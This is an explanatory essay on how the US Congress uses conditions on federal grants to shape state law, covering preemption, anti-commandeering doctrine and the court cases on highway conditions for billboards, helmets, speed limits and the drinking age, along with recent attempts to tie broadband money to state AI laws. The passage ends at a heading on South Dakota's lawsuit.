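# Federal grant conditions as a way to set state policy: from seat belt laws to AI preemption

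## How federal grant conditions work and how they differ from preemption

A conditional grant is federal money offered to a state on terms that the state accepts by taking the money. The US Congress has long used such grants to help pay for roads, schools and medical care. As early as 1890, the Morrill Act, which supported state colleges, let the Secretary of the Interior withhold payments from states that failed to meet its conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). Many terms concern only how a state spends the grant, but others ask a state to pass, keep or drop a law. Congress has attached terms of the second kind to highway money, on speed limits, the drinking age and seat belts. In 2025 and 2026, federal politicians tried to use broadband money in a similar way against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

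Federal grants to state and local governments came to about $1.09 trillion in calendar year 2025. This includes $981.1 billion in current grants (St. Louis Fed, *Federal government current transfer payments*, 2026) and $107.2 billion in capital grants (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Capital transfers paid, by government*, 2026). Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance programme for people with low incomes, receives the largest share, which was 56.8% of grant outlays in fiscal year 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service. Highway aid came second at $47.7 billion, or about 4.4%.

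States differ widely in how much they depend on this money. Federal funds made up 36.1% of all state government revenue in fiscal year 2022. The share was 50.5% in Louisiana and 22.2% in North Dakota.

### Preemption and the rule against commandeering

State legislatures hold general lawmaking power, so a state can regulate driving, schools or insurance without specific authorisation from the federal Constitution. Congress can pass a law only under a power the Constitution grants it, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. Under the Tenth Amendment, powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor denies to the states remain with the states or the people.

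Where Congress has power to legislate, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, courts infer Congress's intent to displace state law from the structure of the federal law. Suppose Congress set disclosure rules for AI developers and barred states from adding their own. A company facing a fine under a state disclosure law could cite the federal statute in its defence, and a court would refuse to enforce the state rule. The federal law would apply without the state's consent and without any federal payment to the state.

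Congress cannot get the same result by ordering state governments to act. The Supreme Court established this anti-commandeering rule in New York v. United States (1992). A 1985 federal act required states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste, either through regional compacts or at their own sites. A state that failed had to take ownership of the waste within its borders and accept liability for any damage, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New York v. United States (1992)*. New York, which belonged to no compact, sued. The Court struck down this "take title" provision by six votes to three.

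The Court upheld the act's milder measures, which the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *New York v. United States* (1992), lists as conditions on grants, surcharges on disposal and denial of access to disposal sites. So the case that established the anti-commandeering rule also confirmed that Congress may attach consequences to a state's choice.

Five years later the Court extended the rule from legislatures to officials. The Brady Act of 1993 told local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a "reasonable effort", within five business days, to find out whether a would-be handgun buyer could lawfully own the weapon. The duty was to last only until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, objected to having to carry out a federal programme. In *Printz, Sheriff/Coroner, Ravalli County, Montana v. United States* (1997), the Court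 agreed with them by five votes to four. Defenders of the act had argued that a routine check involves no policymaking and leaves state officials answerable for their own decisions. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion rejected that argument and refused to weigh the benefits of the checks against the burden on the sheriffs. The majority held that the federal government may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory programme, however small the task.

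The same rule bars Congress from ordering states not to legislate. A 1992 federal statute prohibited states from authorising sports gambling, and in Murphy v. NCAA (2018) the Court held that this too was a command to state legislatures. The federal side had defended the statute as ordinary preemption, but the justices disagreed because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains, Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private actors. A statute can do this by regulating private parties directly or by giving them a federal right to be free from state regulation, according to *Tenth Amendment* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution.

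The validity of a preemption statute can therefore depend heavily on its wording. A federal statute that said only "no state shall pass a law on AI" would be open to the objection that succeeded in Murphy. A statute that gave AI developers a right to operate free of certain state rules would be much easier to defend, although its practical effect might be almost the same.

### The power to spend

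Article I of the Constitution lets Congress tax and spend for the "general Welfare", and Congress may attach conditions to the money it spends. The Court observed in both New York and Printz that conditions on funding avoid the commandeering problem, as the Constitution Annotated notes. The reasoning is that the state consents to the conditions. A state that turns down a grant keeps its own law and goes without the money. If it accepts, its own legislature passes or repeals the law, and a later legislature can reverse that choice if it is willing to give up the money.

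One reason the Court gave in Murphy for the anti-commandeering rule is that voters should be able to tell which government to credit or blame for a policy. Requiring states to consent to grant conditions only partly achieves this. State legislators vote for the policy, but they may do so to get federal money and tell their constituents that the federal government left them little choice.

The Supreme Court set out a test in South Dakota v. Dole (1987) that limits the conditions Congress can attach to grants. The Court treats financial pressure as coercion when it leaves a state no real choice but to accept.

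Besides the statute that creates a grant, a state may have to follow regulations and guidance from the agency that runs it and government-wide rules from the White House budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency needs authority from Congress for the conditions it adds. The President has less power than Congress over both grant conditions and preemption. Bullock explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute but a president generally cannot do so by order, and that whether an agency can lawfully refuse to pay may depend on whether it has statutory authority.

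### Types of grant and types of term

In a formula grant, Congress or the agency fixes the factors that determine each state's share, such as population, income or miles driven. A state's share under a formula in the statute is called its apportionment. Most federal highway aid is distributed this way. In a discretionary grant, which the Congressional Research Service calls a project grant, applicants compete and agency officials choose among them. This gives officials much more room to favour one state over another than a formula does. To withhold formula money, they need a legal basis for denying a state money that Congress has already assigned to it.

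"Discretionary" also has a confusing second meaning in federal budgeting, where it describes money that Congress appropriates from year to year, as opposed to mandatory spending such as Medicaid. Bullock uses this sense in estimating that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of roughly a trillion dollars a year. Some of that money goes out by formula, so an agency cannot necessarily choose how to distribute it.

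Grant terms also vary in reach. A state that takes money for a bridge must spend it on the bridge, keep accounts and submit to audits. Other terms apply to nearly every federal grant. The best known is the ban on discrimination by race, colour or national origin in Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In her summary of the 1984 study *Regulatory Federalism* for the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal advisory body, Stephanie Becker cites a 1980 inventory of 59 such requirements. Of these, 36 served social and economic aims and 23 dealt with administration and finance.

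A crossover condition makes money from one programme depend on what a state does in another field. Becker, who calls it a "crossover sanction", gives the 55 mph speed limit as an example. After the oil embargo of 1973, federal officials urged states to lower their speed limits to save fuel, and 29 did. Congress then barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving highway projects in any state with a limit above 55 mph. Speed limits were still set by state law, but the remaining 21 states lowered theirs within two months. The fuel shortage might have led some of them to do so anyway, but the speed of the change suggests that the threat of losing money mattered. Congress repealed the condition in 1995, and 33 states immediately raised their limits, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crossover Sanctions*.

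The same Center for the Study of Federalism entry describes crossover sanctions as a way to influence policies over which Congress has no constitutional authority. That description fits speed limits better than AI. Congress cannot order a state to enact a speed limit, but it could preempt at least some state AI laws directly, so a grant condition on AI is an alternative to a power Congress already has.

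### Penalties and bonuses: a worked example

Congress can tie federal funding to a state's policy choices in several ways. Under a withholding penalty, a state that does not comply loses part of its apportionment. A transfer penalty keeps the state's total the same but moves part of it to another purpose, such as road safety. An incentive grant pays extra to states that comply and takes nothing from the rest.

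In this invented example, a state has an annual budget of $8 billion, including a federal highway apportionment of $600 million (7.5%). Congress wants the state to pass a traffic law and considers a 10% withholding penalty, a 2% transfer penalty and a bonus worth 5% of the apportionment.

| Device | What happens | Amount | Share of the $8 billion budget | Federal highway and safety money for the year |
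|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% withholding penalty | The state refuses and loses money | $60 million | 0.75% | $540 million |
| 2% transfer penalty | The state refuses and must use some money for safety | $12 million | 0.15% | $600 million |
| 5% incentive grant | The state complies and gains money | $30 million | 0.375% | $630 million |

The state keeps the full $600 million and may spend it as planned if it complies under either penalty. If it refuses under the incentive grant, it also keeps the $600 million but does not receive the bonus.

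The transfer penalty is the mildest of the three. The state still receives every dollar, but it must spend $12 million on safety, leaving $588 million for its usual highway work. This restriction may have little effect if the state had already planned to spend $12 million of its own on road safety. It could use the transferred money for that and spend its own on construction, unless the statute forbade the swap.

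The state would lose money every year it refused, for a total of $300 million over five years. Each year's loss would be less than 1% of the state's whole budget, but the highway department would be hit harder because it would lose a tenth of its federal money. Road contractors would probably raise that loss with legislators.

A penalty and a bonus of the same size can also differ politically. A $60 million bonus and a $60 million withholding penalty create the same financial difference between complying and refusing. But the penalty takes away money the state was counting on, perhaps for projects already under way, while a state that passes up a bonus is no worse off. Congress also has to find new money for a bonus, whereas it can threaten to withhold funds without appropriating anything.

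### Why "unrelated" is a contested description

Opponents of a crossover condition often call it unrelated to the grant, meaning that the money is for one thing and the condition concerns another. That is true of crossover conditions almost by definition. The legal requirement of relatedness is looser. The condition must bear on the federal interest in the programme that supplies the money, so a court may find it related to the grant even when opponents are right that it concerns something else.

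A seat belt law is fairly closely connected to federal road funding because both serve safe travel, although a state could build excellent roads without one. The federal government pays for roads so that people can travel on them, and seat belts reduce the harm when those people crash.

The connection between an AI law and broadband cable is less direct. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to justify withholding broadband money by asserting that differing state AI laws threaten federally funded networks and the growth of AI applications that rely on fast connections. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law that makes AI companies disclose information would hardly affect anyone's ability to build a network.

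The order's argument is stronger if it is about demand for broadband. If state laws held back useful AI services, fewer households might want fast connections, and the public would get less from the networks it had paid for. But each of these steps needs evidence, and the same reasoning would also apply to state laws on video streaming, online gambling or sales tax.

The dispute depends largely on how broadly the purpose of a grant is described. Hardly any AI laws are related to broadband funding if its purpose is to lay cable, but most are if its purpose is to support a thriving digital economy. The content of the state law also matters. A rule restricting the AI software that network operators use to manage traffic would plausibly relate to a broadband programme, while a rule on AI in hiring would have almost no connection to it.

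## Early court rulings and the first highway conditions

Congress was attaching conditions to state grants before South Dakota v. Dole, the 1987 drinking-age case to which Route Fifty's *4 Times the Federal Government Held State Highway Funding Hostage* (2014) traces the precedent for threatening states' road money. The Supreme Court heard a state's complaint about a conditional grant in 1923, and by 1987 Congress had used highway money to press states on billboards, motorcycle helmets and speed limits. The early rulings mostly favoured Congress, although in 1936 the Court came close to ending the practice.

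### From Mellon to Steward Machine

The Maternity Act of 1921 offered states federal money to reduce deaths among mothers and infants. A state that accepted had to work with a federal bureau and report on its spending, and the bureau could withhold payment if it found that the state had misspent the money. Massachusetts declined the grant and sued. It objected to having to choose between yielding some of its reserved powers and losing its share of the money. It also complained that industrial states like Massachusetts bore most of the cost.

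In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the state's case for want of jurisdiction, along with a taxpayer's suit against the same act, without deciding whether the act was constitutional. But its reasons for dismissing the state's case became a standard defence of conditional grants. The Court said that the act did not require the state to do anything. If Congress had hoped to tempt states into giving up their powers, a state could defeat that hope by "the simple expedient of not yielding". The Court also said that the only burden was federal taxation, which fell on the state's inhabitants, and that Congress was entitled to tax them.

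This answer barely addresses the most practical part of the complaint, which was that people in Massachusetts paid federal taxes whether or not their state joined the programme. If the state refused the grant, they would still be paying for services elsewhere. States face the same problem with highway conditions, because drivers everywhere pay the federal fuel taxes that support road grants.

The Court was much more suspicious of federal money in 1936. To raise crop prices, the Agricultural Adjustment Act taxed processors of farm products and paid the proceeds to farmers who agreed to plant less. The receivers of the Hoosac Mills Corporation challenged the tax on cotton and won 6–3, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Butler*.

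Justice Owen Roberts's majority opinion in *United States v. Butler* began by reading Congress's spending power broadly. James Madison had argued that Congress could spend only on subjects the Constitution elsewhere placed under its control. Alexander Hamilton thought it could spend on anything that served the general welfare, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Hamilton. That part of the decision lets Congress pay for things it has no power to regulate.

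The majority still struck down the act. It regarded farm production as a matter for the states and rejected the claim that farmers were free to refuse the payments. A cotton grower who refused would earn less, and neighbours who accepted could undersell him, which might ruin him. Roberts called this "coercion by economic pressure". He added that even a purely voluntary scheme would be unconstitutional, because Congress could not buy compliance that it had no power to require.

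Taken literally, that last argument would have ruled out many conditional grants. Roberts limited it by distinguishing a law that states the terms on which money will be spent from one that pays people to sign contracts submitting to federal regulation. Justice Harlan Stone, who dissented, thought the distinction made no difference. He also rejected the claim of coercion, since a third of cotton farms stayed out of the programme in 1934 and 13% did in 1935.

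Stone wrote that "threat of loss, not hope of gain, is the essence of economic coercion". This reasoning was a good defence of payments to farmers, and it would also protect incentive grants to states. It gives less support to withholding penalties, which work by threat of loss.

Less than a year and a half after Butler, the Court moved much closer to Stone's view. The Social Security Act of 1935 imposed a payroll tax on employers with eight or more workers. Employers could subtract what they had paid into a state unemployment fund, up to 90% of the federal tax, if the state's law met federal standards. A company that owed $1,000 in federal tax could pay $900 into the state fund and $100 to the US Treasury if its state had an approved law. Otherwise it would pay the whole $1,000 to the Treasury, so a legislature that refused to pass such a law saved its employers nothing and left their workers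 without state unemployment insurance.

The Steward Machine Company, an Alabama employer, sued to recover its tax and argued that the credit coerced states into passing laws that Congress wanted. The timing of those laws gave the argument some support. Before 1935, only Wisconsin had an unemployment insurance law. Six states passed one in 1935, four of them just before the federal act, followed by 28 more in 1936 and another eight in the first months of 1937.

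Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained the rush differently in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937). He wrote that many states had wanted unemployment insurance but feared its cost would put their employers at a disadvantage against competitors in other states. Massachusetts had written its 1935 law to take effect only if the federal bill passed or if eleven states from a list of competitors imposed similar costs. By taxing employers everywhere, Congress removed the advantage of holding out, which made it easier for states to adopt a policy they already favoured.

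Cardozo accepted that a tax rebate tempts a state to act. But he wrote that treating temptation as coercion would "plunge the law in endless difficulties", because every choice has some motive behind it. If pressure could become compulsion, the point at which it did so would be "a question of degree", and he found that Alabama had not reached it. The state had chosen its own law, did not complain of duress and could repeal the law whenever it liked. Cardozo also used this freedom to distinguish Butler, where the farmers had bound themselves by contract and no state had consented.

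The majority in the five-to-four decision did not say how much pressure would be too much. It also declined to approve a tax that a state could escape only by passing a law unrelated to any national concern. This reservation was an early form of the relatedness requirement.

### Oklahoma's highway commissioner

Highway money came into these cases through a dispute over one man's political activity. The Hatch Act barred state officials from taking an active part in party politics if their main work was on a federally funded activity. France Paris joined Oklahoma's State Highway Commission in January 1943 while chairing the state's Democratic committee. That June the committee held a "Victory Dinner" that raised about $30,000 for the party and sold roughly $14.5 million in war bonds. Paris advised the governor on the event, called the meeting to order and introduced the toastmaster.

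The federal Civil Service Commission decided that Paris had broken the rule and should leave the highway job. He had already resigned as party chairman, six days after the commission sent its charges. If Oklahoma kept him as a highway commissioner, the state stood to lose highway grants equal to two years of his pay. That amount was small compared with the more than $2 million in federal road money the state received during the months in dispute.

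Oklahoma kept him and went to court. It lost 5–2 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Oklahoma v. United States Civil Service Commission* (1947). Justice Stanley Reed conceded that the federal government had no power to regulate the local political activities of state officials as such, but held that it could set the terms on which it paid money to the states. Congress wanted the people who handled federal funds to stay out of active party politics, and the Court saw this as a legitimate way to get better public service. Reed repeated *Mellon*'s phrase "not yielding" and pointed out that Oklahoma had not yielded.

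The case was a mild test of federal power because the rule applied to a man who helped run the funded programme, and the penalty was small enough that the state could choose to accept it. The ruling does not establish that Congress may put a state's entire road budget at risk over a law with little connection to roads.

The ruling did help states by recognizing that Oklahoma could challenge the condition in court. Massachusetts had been unable to get a decision on the merits in 1923, but Oklahoma could get one because the Hatch Act provided for judicial review and highway grants followed a formula. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that payments depended on standards in the statute, not on the "unfettered inclination" of a federal official, so Oklahoma had a legal right to its apportionment and could contest an unlawful deduction.

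### Billboards

In 1958 Congress offered states a bonus for controlling advertising beside interstate highways, equal to half of one percent of the cost of the highway projects. About half the states accepted. The Highway Beautification Act of 1965 then introduced a penalty. From 1968, a state that failed to provide "effective control" of billboards within 660 feet of interstate and other main highways could lose 10% of its federal highway apportionment.

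States responded by passing billboard laws, but the act allowed many signs to stay. Advertisers could still put up billboards in commercial and industrial areas, within limits on size, lighting and spacing that each state agreed with the federal government. Owners of signs that had to come down were entitled to compensation, and the federal government was to pay 75% of it. Congress later excused states from removing a sign if the federal share was not available. When this federal money dwindled, many signs that broke the rules stayed up without putting the state's highway funds at risk.

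The billboard condition has never ended, so nobody can observe what states would do without it. Some would clearly keep strict rules. Vermont, Maine, Hawaii and Alaska ban almost all billboards, which is far more than federal law requires.

### Motorcycle helmets

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 required each state to run a road safety programme that met federal standards. A state without an approved programme could lose its federal safety grants and 10% of its highway construction money. In 1967 the Department of Transportation added a motorcycle helmet requirement, which was not in the act, through a standard issued under it. States then began to pass universal helmet laws, which cover riders of every age.

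By 1975, every state except California, Illinois and Utah had a universal motorcycle helmet law. When the Department of Transportation moved to penalise those three, Congress barred it in 1976 from requiring helmet laws for riders aged 18 or over, removing the financial threat. In the next four years or so, roughly 27 of the 47 states with universal laws repealed them or limited them, usually to young riders, leaving about 20 with universal laws. Congress tied highway money to helmet laws again in 1991, but only for a few years.

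The repeals gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure the laws' effect, because many states repealed their laws within a short period while others kept theirs. Watson, Zador and Wilks compared the two groups in a 1980 article in the *American Journal of Public Health* and found that motorcyclist deaths typically rose by almost 40% after a repeal, relative to the number expected if the law had stayed. In a 1986 article in *Policy Sciences*, Graham and Lee used a statistical model of state death rates over several years and estimated a smaller increase of 12% to 22%.

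In a state that would otherwise have had 100 motorcyclist deaths a year, these estimates imply 12 to 40 more. The range is wide partly because motorcycling was changing in the late 1970s, and a simple count of deaths before and after repeal would mix the effect of the law with that of more riding. Comparing states accounts for national trends, but riding may still have grown faster in the states that repealed their laws. Still, both studies found a substantial increase, which makes sense because many riders stop wearing helmets when the law no longer requires them.

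### The 55 mph speed limit

Congress enacted the speed limit condition as an emergency measure on 2 January 1974, according to *People v. Williams* (1985), a California court decision. It later made the limit permanent. The penalty put every new federally aided highway project in a state at risk, which was far harsher than the 10% that states risked over billboards and helmets. But Congress made compliance easy. A governor could lower the limit by administrative action where state law allowed it, and states could use federal funds to pay the full cost of changing the signs.

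TIME reported that Nevada was the last state to comply, in 1975, so it may have taken longer than the two months in Becker's account. That year a state highway official, Grant Bastian, spoke against a speed limit bill in the Nevada Legislature. He joked that he would like Nevadans to burn as much petrol as possible to raise fuel tax revenue, but warned legislators that a higher limit would cost the state its federal highway money.

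The lower speed limit slowed drivers only briefly. In 1978 Congress began requiring states to report how many vehicles exceeded 55 mph. Under a 1981 amendment, a state where more than half of vehicles were speeding would lose up to 5% of certain highway apportionments at first, and up to 10% from fiscal year 1984. The same amendment repealed the incentive grants that had accompanied the reporting rule.

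The officials in charge of the penalty had little enthusiasm for it. Raymond Barnhart, who led the Federal Highway Administration, called the speed limit "a stinking law" in April 1981 but said he would enforce it. He also said he would not penalise states for cutting their speeding fines (Bobit, 1981, *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*). States took advantage of such tolerance. Montana charged daytime drivers who broke the limit $5 for wasting energy. By 1982 several states had weakened their penalties, and members of Congress, worried about falling compliance, asked the Transportation Research Board for a study.

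In 1983, President Reagan's staff looked for a way around the law. The statute set a maximum reduction for weak enforcement but no minimum, so a presidential assistant asked whether the Secretary could impose a token reduction. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, advised strongly against it in *National Maximum Speed Limit* (1983). He wrote that it would use a "loophole" to defeat the intent of Congress and would reward states for passing a 55 mph law and then ignoring it.

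Figures for 1985 suggest that many states were only just complying. At least four in ten drivers broke the limit in 37 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 States Face Loss of Highway Funds for Ignoring Speed Limit* (1986). Arizona, Rhode Island, Vermont and New Hampshire were over the 50% threshold, with Arizona highest at 56.4%. Five other states reported rates between 49.7% and 49.9%.

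Such a cluster just below the threshold could be partly chance, but states had the motive and the means to produce it. They collected the data themselves and could adjust the results for speedometer and sampling errors. *Highway Safety* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined six states and found that they generally followed federal guidelines. But some monitoring took place near traffic lights, merging lanes or residential areas, where drivers slow down anyway.

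California's position shows why a state might settle for this. It reported a violation rate of 49.7% and could lose as much as $30 million a year if the rate rose above the federal threshold. Its highway patrol already wrote more than a million speeding tickets a year. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that reducing speeding substantially might cost more in extra officers than the state would lose in federal money.

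Congress loosened the condition in 1987 by letting states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates. About 40 states did so. The Christian Science Monitor's *Drivers Who Speed May Cost States Money* reported that the new law did not require these states to monitor speeds on those roads. A state could therefore remove some of its fastest roads from its compliance figures by raising their limit.

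### Nevada v. Skinner

In 1985 Nevada's legislature challenged the condition by authorising a speed limit of 70 mph, with a clause that would cancel the increase as soon as federal officials threatened the state's highway aid. According to TIME, legislators hoped that a seat belt requirement in the same package would persuade the federal government to grant an exemption.

Nevada posted a 70 mph speed limit on 33 miles of Interstate 80 at 7:30 a.m. on 1 July 1986. About a minute later, a Federal Highway Administration official in Nevada gave notice that the agency would withhold all future highway funds, and the new limit expired, which gave the state a test case. Its attorney general, Brian McKay, called the federal position "pure coercion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bucking the 55 m.p.h. speed limit*.

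In *State of Nevada v. Skinner* (1989), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against Nevada. The state had argued that it had no real choice because it would otherwise lose about 95% of its highway funds. The opinion describes the figure in one place as a share of Nevada's highway funds, but elsewhere implies that Nevada meant the share of its federal money at risk. The opinion does not show that federal grants paid for 95% of the state's spending on roads.

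The judges used this difficulty to question the whole idea of coercion. A court could compare the threatened loss with the programme's total budget, with the federal contribution or with all of the state's income. It could also ask whether the state had other ways to pay for roads. Nevada had no income tax, and the judges doubted that losing a grant could ever coerce a state that was free to raise its own taxes. They noted that no federal court had yet ruled for a state on grounds of coercion.

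The court held that Congress could have set a national speed limit directly under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Highways carry much of the country's trade, and Congress could reasonably believe that a lower limit would save fuel and prevent accidents. The court saw withholding money as a milder way to reach the same result, so the amount of pressure did not matter. It therefore did not decide whether the coercion limit still existed.

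The Ninth Circuit's reasoning rested partly on the assumption that Congress could order a state to adopt a speed limit. The Supreme Court ruled out such orders three years later in New York v. United States. Congress might still regulate drivers on major roads itself, but it would need federal officers or willing states to enforce the limit. A highway condition let Congress use state laws and state police, which it could not have ordered states to provide.

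### Deaths, fuel and the end of the national limit

The best evidence on the limit's effects comes from the 1984 study that Congress requested. The Transportation Research Board committee reviewed the available research and concluded that slower travel was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year, a decade after the change. That was a large effect for a single rule, since about 43,000 people died on US roads in 1983. TIME's *Praising the Speed Limit* gave the study's estimate of fuel savings as 167,000 barrels of oil a day, only about 1% of national consumption.

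*Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* extended the committee's calculations and put a value on drivers' lost time. It found that saving a life cost much more on rural interstates than on the other roads affected. This gave Congress a reasonable case, apart from the political pressure, for treating rural interstates differently in 1987.

In June 1995 the Senate debated ending the national speed limit. The Congressional Record shows that Harry Reid of Nevada proposed to keep it for commercial vehicles only. President Clinton signed the repeal on 28 November, and it took effect in most states on 8 December, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Question and Answers On the Repeal of National Maximum Speed Limit*. If a state's legislature was not in session, the governor could ask for a delay to give it time to set a new limit.

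Opponents of the limit soon declared the repeal a success. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that 66,000 fewer people were injured on the roads in 1997 than in 1995 and estimated a net economic gain of $2 billion to $3 billion a year. However, a fall in total injuries does not show what effect the repeal had, because vehicles, drivers and policing also change from year to year. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study tried to estimate what would have happened under the old limits from 1993 to 2017. It attributed more than 36,000 deaths to higher limits, or about 1,500 a year, as Transport Topics' *Speed Limit Increases Responsible for Thousands of Extra Roadway Fatalities, Study Finds* reported. The total includes the effects of increases that states made long after the repeal, so not all of these deaths follow directly from the 1995 decision.

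### State law after the penalties

The helmet and speed limit conditions changed state law quickly, and many states changed it back once they no longer risked losing federal money. More than half of the states with universal helmet laws abandoned or narrowed them within about four years. The Center for the Study of Federalism noted that 33 states raised their speed limits immediately after the 1995 repeal. The total had reached about 40 a decade later, according to FleetOwner's *Speed limit repeal still controversial*. Legislatures had evidently kept many of these laws only to protect their federal funding.

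However, about 20 states kept universal helmet laws after 1976, and some states left their speed limits alone. They may have come to value the laws through experience, or they may have favoured them from the start. To tell which, we would need evidence of what each legislature wanted before Congress imposed the condition.

While the speed limit penalty lasted, it was much better at getting states to change their laws than at getting them to enforce those laws. Federal officials could see at once whether a state had raised its limit, and the statute specified the response. Weak enforcement was harder to prove, and officials had discretion over the size of the penalty and were reluctant to cut road budgets. Nevada received its notice about a minute after it posted a 70 mph sign. Arizona was out of compliance in 1984 because too many of its drivers were speeding, but the Department of Transportation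 did not settle on a penalty until January 1987, when it chose $510,000, a tenth of the maximum.

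## The drinking age, South Dakota v. Dole and the drunk-driving limit

The drinking-age law of 1984 tied highway money only to the text of state law, so it avoided enforcement disputes like those over the 55 mph speed limit. Within four years every state had a drinking age of 21. The law led to the Supreme Court's ruling in South Dakota v. Dole.

### Different drinking ages and deaths near state borders

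The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, left states free to regulate alcohol. That year 32 states set a drinking age of 21 and 16 chose an age between 18 and 20, according to Miron and Tetelbaum in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* Most of these ages lasted until about 1970, when states began to lower them, and 30 had done so by 1976. The Twenty-sixth Amendment had just given 18-year-olds the vote, and some legislators may also have felt that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to drink.

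Evidence of harm soon followed. *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age* (Grant, 2011) describes a 1973 University of Michigan study, done under a federal contract, which reported that young people's involvement in crashes had risen by 10% to 26% between 1968 and 1971. States started to change direction in 1976, and by 1980 thirteen had raised their drinking ages, generally by one year. Twelve more did so between 1981 and 1983.

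New Jersey raised its drinking age to 21 in January 1983, but New York's was 19, so a 19-year-old from New Jersey could drive to New York, drink legally and drive home. Christianity Today's *Reagan Supports Raising the Drinking Age Nationwide to 21* (1984) reported that night-time traffic deaths among New Jersey's 19- and 20-year-old drivers had fallen by 26% in a year, but that drunk driving remained a serious problem because of trips to New York. People began to call borders between states with different drinking ages "blood borders".

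New Jersey could stop its own bars from serving 19-year-olds, but not bars in New York. The federal bill's House and Senate sponsors both came from New Jersey, which already had a drinking age of 21 and so would lose no grant money. In effect, they were using federal grants to change a neighbouring state's law.

Much of the public pressure came from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which Candy Lightner founded after a drunk driver killed her daughter in 1980. By 1984 MADD claimed 300,000 members in 44 states, according to *The National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, a critical account by the National Youth Rights Association, which opposes the law. A Gallup poll in January 1983 found that 77% of Americans wanted a uniform drinking age of 21. John Volpe, a former transportation secretary who chaired President Reagan's commission on drunk driving, said that ten or twelve years earlier he had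 felt lucky to get one television camera at a meeting on the subject. The commission's first hearing in Oklahoma City drew four cameras.

Before turning to a penalty, Congress passed a 1982 law that made a drinking age of 21 one of the criteria for extra road safety grants. In its final report in November 1983, the commission recommended letting the Secretary of Transportation cut off all federal highway money to states with a lower age, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Ronald Reagan (1981-1989)*, an account by James Burnley, a later transportation secretary. Members of Congress proposed a partial cut instead.

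Reagan favoured a drinking age of 21 but thought each state should decide. In January 1984 he publicly rejected his own commission's call for a uniform age. Progress in the states then slowed. Four states had raised their drinking age to 21 since the previous autumn, bringing the total to 23, but attempts to raise it failed in 19 states in 1984. On 13 June the administration announced that it would support the penalty.

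A week later Reagan explained the change at a New Jersey high school, in a speech published by the Reagan Library (1984). He admitted that some people would find it at odds with his belief that states should solve state problems. But he argued that the problem was national because teenagers were crossing state lines to drink, and that the states would still have a choice. Politics probably played a part too. The University Daily Kansan's *Reagan makes drinking age bill a law* (1984), a wire report, mentioned election-year pressure on Congress and quoted Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole on a "groundswell" of public support. The Senate voted 81–16 for the measure, and Reagan signed it on 17 July.

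### The penalty and the order in which states complied

The law, section 158 of Title 23 of the U.S. Code, withholds federal funds from any state where people under 21 may lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. A state can therefore comply without banning drinking at home, but it cannot make an exception for weak beer.

States had until 1 October 1986 to comply. Those that missed the deadline would lose 5% of the highway money covered by the law in fiscal year 1987 and 10% in fiscal year 1988, although they could recover it by raising their drinking age later.

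The original penalty covered only those two years, so a state willing to give up the money could have kept its lower drinking age and faced no further loss. Texas and Kansas passed laws that would let their drinking ages fall again once the federal penalty expired. In April 1986, Congress made the 10% penalty permanent. It also ended refunds of money withheld after September 1988, according to FindLaw's *National minimum drinking age*. The penalty has been 8% since fiscal year 2012, as the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* shows.

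Miron and Tetelbaum list the month in which each state most recently moved to 21:

| When the drinking age of 21 took effect | Number of states | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1945 or earlier | 12 | 12 |
| December 1978 to August 1984 | 9 | 21 |
| 1985 | 11 | 32 |
| 1986 | 11 | 43 |
| March to August 1987 | 5 | 48 |
| April to July 1988 | 2 | 50 |

Reagan's count of 23 states in mid-1984 is slightly higher, probably because some states had passed laws that were not yet in force.

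The timing suggests that the threat of losing federal highway money influenced states. Georgia, Minnesota, North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin raised their drinking age to 21 in September 1986, the last month before the penalty began. Louisiana, Idaho, Montana, Colorado and Ohio missed the first deadline but acted before the penalty doubled in October 1987. South Dakota followed in April 1988, and Wyoming was last.

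Legislators also showed their reluctance in the laws they passed. Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, South Dakota, Texas and West Virginia provided for repeal of their new drinking ages if the courts struck down the federal law. In Minnesota, supporters of the change said it could bring the state up to $133 million in highway money over two years, while opponents called it "federal blackmail", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Opponents also warned that teenagers would drive to Wisconsin to drink, but Wisconsin raised its own drinking age the same month.

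Still, 25 states had raised their drinking ages, though not necessarily to 21, between 1976 and 1983 without a federal penalty, so some of the rest would probably have reached 21 eventually. Jurisdictions could also still refuse. The National Transportation Safety Board noted that Puerto Rico, Guam and American Samoa had not adopted a drinking age of 21 even after all 50 states had.

### South Dakota's lawsuit

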